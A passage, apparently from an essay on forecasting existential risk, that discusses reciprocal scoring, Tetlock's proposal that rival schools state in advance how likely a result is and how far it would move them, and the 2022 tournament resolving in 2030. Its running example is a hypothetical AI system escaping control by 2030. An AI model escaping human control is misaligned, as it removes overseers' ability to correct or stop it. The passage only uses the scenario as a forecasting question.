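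The figures in the table are only her opinion. A sceptic might say that an escaped AI system would be no evidence about the chance of catastrophe, and neither of them can be proved right by 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* would partly address this problem by scoring people on how well they predict one another's views of a question, which brings back the circularity of reciprocal scoring.

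A simpler use for such questions is to stop people from explaining away whatever happens. Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools of thought to state in advance how likely each thinks a result is and how far it would change their minds. If the worried forecaster gives an escape a 60 per cent chance and the sceptic gives it 10, an escape should shift a neutral reader's odds towards her view by a factor of six, and its absence should shift them towards his by a factor of 2.25. Either forecaster could still refuse to change their mind, but everyone else could see that they had refused.

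The 2022 tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about the long run from those who don't.
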